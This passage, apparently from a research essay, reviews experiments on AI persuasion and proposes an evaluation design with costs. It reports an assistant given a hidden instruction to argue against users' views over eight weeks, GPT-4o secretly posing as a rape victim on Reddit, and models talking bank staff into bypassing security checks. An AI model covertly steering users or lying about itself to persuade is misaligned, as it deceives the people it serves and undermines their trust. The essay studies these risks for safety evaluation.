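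Petitions and small donations are least informative when the threat is someone using a model to talk bank employees into resetting a password without the required checks. Signing a petition is legal, respectable and takes a minute, whereas the employee would be breaking a rule, might lose their job and could ask a colleague first. The average effect also hardly matters here, because the attacker needs only one employee to give in. If each employee has a 1% chance of giving in, an attacker who approaches 100 of them independently has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A test in which none of 300 people gave in would still be compatible with a rate of 1%. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* likewise stresses that even a low success rate matters for severe crimes.

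An attitude test can overstate the change in what people write, as with conspiracy theories, or understate it, as with the one-sided writing assistant. Evaluators therefore need to score the posts themselves, including some that people wrote without help, to see whether the slant persists after people stop using the assistant.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

These measures still leave open how often a persuasive conversation would take place. Velez and colleagues tested this by keeping the measure the same and changing the setting. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a purpose-built AI assistant for everyday tasks. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

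- For 1,422 people, a hidden instruction told the assistant to argue against their view of universal basic income. It was to do so in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally.
- Another 1,106 people had the same assistant without the instruction.
- The remaining 632 also had the ordinary assistant, but after eight weeks they had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of a survey. Everyone else had a chat about autumn.

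Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval 0.00 to 0.07), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41). Both figures come from the same three questions, so the tenfold gap can't be due to a difference in measures.

Part of the gap arose because the assistant rarely had a chance to argue its side. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered basic income in a conversation, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested questions to everyone's home page. By the end, 40% had still never encountered it. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by this increase gives an effect of about 0.068 on the people it reached.

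Failing to reach people therefore explains a factor of two, which leaves a factor of about five unexplained. The covert arguments were brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open chat. Many of these arguments were also days or weeks old by the time of the survey, while the open conversation had just ended. Among people whose chats had offered an opening for the subject in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, but this group wasn't randomised. Hearing more arguments didn't seem to increase the effect. The third of users whose earlier chats offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as the third with the fewest, but their attitudes moved no further.

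A pilot on the same platform suggests that hidden persuasion works better when people are already discussing the subject. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that had been secretly instructed either to defend social media's effects on mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 of that remained three weeks later.

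Pushing harder could also drive users away. Even with the restrained instruction, people in the covert group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it (by 0.12 and 0.11 standard deviations). But the experiment covered only one fairly obscure issue, and Velez and colleagues did not measure what people did afterward. They cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small, so they don't know how long either effect lasted.

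### Two readings of the gap

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into persuasive conversations. Chen and colleagues had found the same obstacle when they advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025) argues that some content reaches hundreds of times more people than typical content, while hardly any is hundreds of times more persuasive. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also considers attention harder to get than agreement.

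Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that there is no evidence of such persuasion outside experiments. This lack of evidence is a good reason to doubt large effects but a weak one to doubt small ones. In the mock vote, Velez and colleagues couldn't distinguish a 1-point covert effect from zero even with 2,566 people and random assignment, so nobody would spot one in election results.

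A method with a weaker effect per person can also be more dangerous if it reaches more people. Suppose an advertisement for an openly persuasive chatbot reaches a million people and 0.9% of them talk to it, as in the Meta test. If each conversation had the 21-point effect on voting that Velez and colleagues found, the campaign would gain about 1,900 votes. A hidden instruction in an assistant with a million regular users would gain about 10,000 votes if its effect were 1 point, though the interval runs from a loss of 16,000 to a gain of 37,000. Only someone who controls a popular assistant could add such an instruction, and the users in the experiment were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week.

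On the other reading, attitude tests miss much of the danger. They do not measure whether supporters act without changing their minds. Even if exposure is rare, that does little to protect an employee whom an attacker has targeted and can keep contacting. People also do not always choose to be exposed, as the campaign texts show. Exposure may be growing too. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that millions of Americans ask chatbots about elections, although Velez and colleagues cite an analysis in which elections and voting made up only about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

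Laboratory rules may also limit how persuasive models can be in experiments. Linch cites a study in which Zurich researchers secretly had GPT-4o argue with Reddit users while it posed as, among others, a rape victim. The model apparently changed minds more often than 98% of users did, whereas raters hired by OpenAI had placed its arguments at about the 78th percentile. The two percentiles come from different comparisons, but an experiment that forbids such lies can't measure how well they work.

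Both readings can be right because they concern different threats. An attitude score probably overstates how far a model could shift public opinion through conversations that people must choose to have, and it is nearly useless for judging whether the model could rouse supporters or deceive one employee. Raising or lowering the threshold can't correct both errors.

### A minimum test and its cost

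One main experiment and a smaller exercise would cover most of these threats. In the main experiment, a developer would randomly assign people to the new model, the previous model or a neutral chat, with 1,570 in each group. If about half of people sign, that gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between two groups, and an interval of ± 3.5 points. Groups of 200 would give ± 10. Everyone would:

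1. rate their support from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and again a month later;
2. receive the same petition, whatever their rating;
3. write a short post, which coders score without knowing the group;
4. say whether the conversation changed their mind.

In the smaller exercise, 600 people would play staff who must follow a security rule and would lose a £5 bonus if they break it. The model would try to talk half of them into breaking the rule, and the other half would receive a plain request. Losing £5 is far milder than losing a job, so a low rate of rule-breaking would be only modest reassurance.

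The developer would also need to follow some rules in reporting the results:

- Name the threats, outcomes and lines before collecting data.
- Publish every outcome in its original units with an interval, separately for supporters and everyone else, and don't average different outcomes.
- Treat a model as below a line only if the whole interval is below it. If the interval includes the line, the result is inconclusive.
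- Repeat any outcome that crosses its line with new participants.
- State how many people the model could reach and by what route, separately from its effect on each person.

The petition experiments paid about £12 an hour. At that rate, and assuming 20 minutes for the main session, the costs are roughly:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 4,710 people × £4 | £18,840 |
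| Follow-up after a month | 3,500 people × £1 | £3,500 |
| Security exercise | 600 people × £11, including the bonus | £6,600 |
| Recruitment fees | Assumed to be a third of the payments above | £9,650 |
| Human coding of 600 posts by two people | 40 hours × £20 | £800 |
| Total | | £39,390 |

Running the model would add little to the cost. Chen and colleagues paid about $0.05 per conversation, though newer models may cost more. Repeating the petition test with 2,600 people in each of two groups would add about £28,000. These figures exclude staff time.

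Measuring exposure costs more. Velez and colleagues paid participants $4 for each active week, $2 for each weekly survey and $10 for the final survey. From the start of the covert persuasion, each person could earn up to $56, which would have totaled about $177,000 if all 3,160 had completed everything. Few developers would spend that on every release, but several could share one experiment a year and use its exposure estimates for all their models.
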